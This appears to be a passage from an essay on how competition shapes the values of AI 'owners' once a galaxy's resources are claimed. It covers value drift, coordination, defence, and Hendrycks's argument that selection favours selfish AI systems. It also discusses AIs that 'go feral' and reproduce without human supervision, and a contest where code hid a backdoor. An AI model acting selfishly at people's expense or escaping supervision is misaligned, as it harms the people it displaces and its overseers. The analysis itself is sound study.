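Checking each successor's values might take too few resources to matter. A star's output could power a vast amount of testing, and an owner could reuse a good method on every later successor. But if each new kind of mind needed a new method, owners would have to keep developing them. The pressure to skip checks should weaken once unclaimed resources run out, since careless owners can no longer win empty territory by moving first, and at technological maturity there are few improvements left to rush. Total carelessness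 is also a poor strategy, because a lineage that passes on nothing reliably can't pass on its advantages.

Owners may also change their values on purpose. MacAskill's examples include a religious zealot who removes the ability to doubt, and a person who chooses to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to obey. Such changes are hard to undo, so they accumulate. Suppose 1 percent of the owners still open to change revise their values each century, and one revision in ten makes the new values permanent. After 100,000 years, 63 percent of owners would have permanent values, and after 460,000 years, 99 percent would. These values can become common without helping anyone gain territory, because owners who adopt them never give them up.

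Something an owner does as a means can become an end. Millidge describes many human values as shortcuts. "Thou shalt not steal" summarizes a long calculation about how other people respond to theft, and people who learn the rule come to care about honesty for its own sake. An owner that has guarded its borders for a million years might similarly come to value guarding them even when nobody threatens it. This is less likely if the owner can work out the best action in every case, because it then needs no shortcuts. The owner could also check for such a change by comparing its current aims with a stored record of the original ones.

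### Three ways to stop the competition

Even if variation remains, owners may be able to keep competition from acting on it. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. If only a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage could prevent it, then its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

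For example, probabilities of 70, 60 and 50 percent give a minimum of 21 percent. Someone who gave all three the same probability would have to set it at 21 percent or less to bring the minimum below 1 percent. Assadi uses the formula to show how confident a person must be to dismiss the possibility, and doesn't endorse any particular figures.

A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants everyone to adopt. Assadi notes that one country might become strong enough to impose such a government through a burst of growth. Britain's share of the world economy rose from about 1 percent to about 15 percent during the industrial revolution. Such bursts should be much rarer after closure, when technology is mature and no empty land remains, so a government of the whole territory would probably have to form earlier. It would also have to last, since a million years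 of rule would cover less than a thousandth of one percent of the 150 billion years before groups of galaxies lose contact. Even while it lasted, factions inside it could keep competing.

Strong coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved to the next spot each day. They monitored and enforced the system themselves. Owners in a full galaxy would share one of the fishers' advantages, since they would know who their neighbors were and have to live with them.

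Enforcing an agreement is harder when its terms can make one side stronger. Assadi imagines two countries that agree the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources accordingly and avoid fighting, but the first country might then use its larger share to demand more. The two sides could jointly build robots to enforce the deal if they could trust each other's code, but malicious code can be hard to spot. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest wrote software for inspecting nuclear weapons that looked harmless but secretly accepted fakes. The winning entry let an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead.

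Assadi also considers whether wealth would make agreement easier, since rich people gain less from each extra dollar and so have less reason to fight for it. This reasoning may not apply to agents that always want more, especially locusts.

**A strong defensive advantage** is the most promising of the three conditions after closure, because it lets each owner ignore its rivals without trusting them. Assadi mainly means defence against conquest, so stopping competition completely would also require protection against persuasion, infiltration and losing share through trade. None of the three conditions prevents an owner's values from drifting inside its own borders.

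### Which values competition leaves

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects competition, if it continues, to favor selfishness. He argues that companies and governments will adopt whichever AI systems work best, and that systems with weaker moral constraints will tend to win because they have more options. For example, a system told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding one can, and more. AI systems could also go through millions of generations in one human lifetime, so a few careful developers would not be enough to prevent the shift toward selfishness.

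*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, calls any trait selfish if it increases AI systems' influence at people's expense, so a system can be selfish without malice. One that takes over a job and leaves the people who did it unemployed would count, even if it had no idea what a person was.

Boudry and Friederich reply that meeting Lewontin's conditions isn't enough to produce selfishness. For thousands of years, farmers and breeders have decided which animals reproduce, often selecting intensely for obedience and gentleness. Engineers likewise choose which AI systems to copy. They can also foresee some of the effects of a change, redesign a system from scratch and borrow ideas from competitors, which makes the process less like natural selection. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral"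 and reproduced without human supervision. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven way to make selfish and aggressive creatures, whether biological or artificial.

Both arguments can be right about a closed frontier, but at different levels. Within its own territory, an owner can breed its helpers for loyalty, as people breed dogs. Unless there is a world government, nobody breeds the owners, so selection among them is closer to selection among feral animals, though it may be slow. Boudry and Friederich class the growth of empires as a marginal form of natural selection, because empires can grow without clearly reproducing. Similarly, a few owners that live forever could gain and lose land for a long time without producing many new types of owner.

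Millidge is more hopeful about what survives competition. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single type has replaced the rest. When one type becomes very common, others gain by specializing against it. Competition also rewards groups that cooperate, and Millidge traces affection, friendship and anger at cheats to this advantage. A society of competing AI systems might develop similar values for the same reasons.

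Millidge thinks this requires agents with roughly equal power that can communicate, benefit from dealing with each other and remember who cheated. Closure makes repeated dealings more likely, because colonists racing outward may never meet the same stranger twice, while neighbors in a full galaxy can expect to deal with each other for billions of years. Suppose two owners each gain 3 from a deal if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while a cheat gains 5 from an honest partner. If one act of cheating ends all trust, the cheat gains an extra 2 once and loses 2 in every later deal. Honesty is then the better choice if the chance of another deal after each one is above half.

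The other conditions are less likely to hold. Messages between distant owners are slow, and a long race may leave some owners far stronger than others. An agent that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers have little to trade. If owners could read each other's minds perfectly, cheating would be impossible, and values that exist to discourage it might disappear.

Agents could also cooperate in ways that people would not recognize as good. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the talk *When does competition lead to recognisable values* argued that evolution could have given tool-using social animals drives as different from human ones as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Even human cooperation has mostly been between people of similar power, and has done little for the animals they farm. The same conditions could produce owners that are honest with each other but indifferent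 to anyone too weak to affect them.

### Defense and copying together

Once unclaimed resources run out, whether values stay fixed, drift or are selected depends largely on how faithfully owners copy themselves and how well they can defend their territory against force, persuasion and infiltration.

If defense is strong and agents copy their values accurately, the values of the first lasting settlers persist. Those settlers may be the colonists who stayed behind while others raced ahead, and chance may have decided which of them arrived first. Patient owners could still gain through trade or by using their fuel slowly. If defense is strong but copying is inaccurate, owners keep their land while their values drift. No rival punishes a change that makes an owner less competitive, so values can change a lot before some of them become permanent.

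If defense is weak and copying is faithful, owners keep their existing values as they compete. The winners are those that watch their borders, inspect their own code and treat messages with suspicion, whatever they ultimately want. If defense is weak and copying is unfaithful, new values keep appearing. Values that spread easily and are hard to replace gain territory, and selection can go on indefinitely.

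| | Faithful copying | Unfaithful copying |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong defense** | First settlers' values | Drift, with no particular values favored |
| **Weak defense** | Vigilance, combined with almost any ultimate aim | Values that spread easily and resist replacement |
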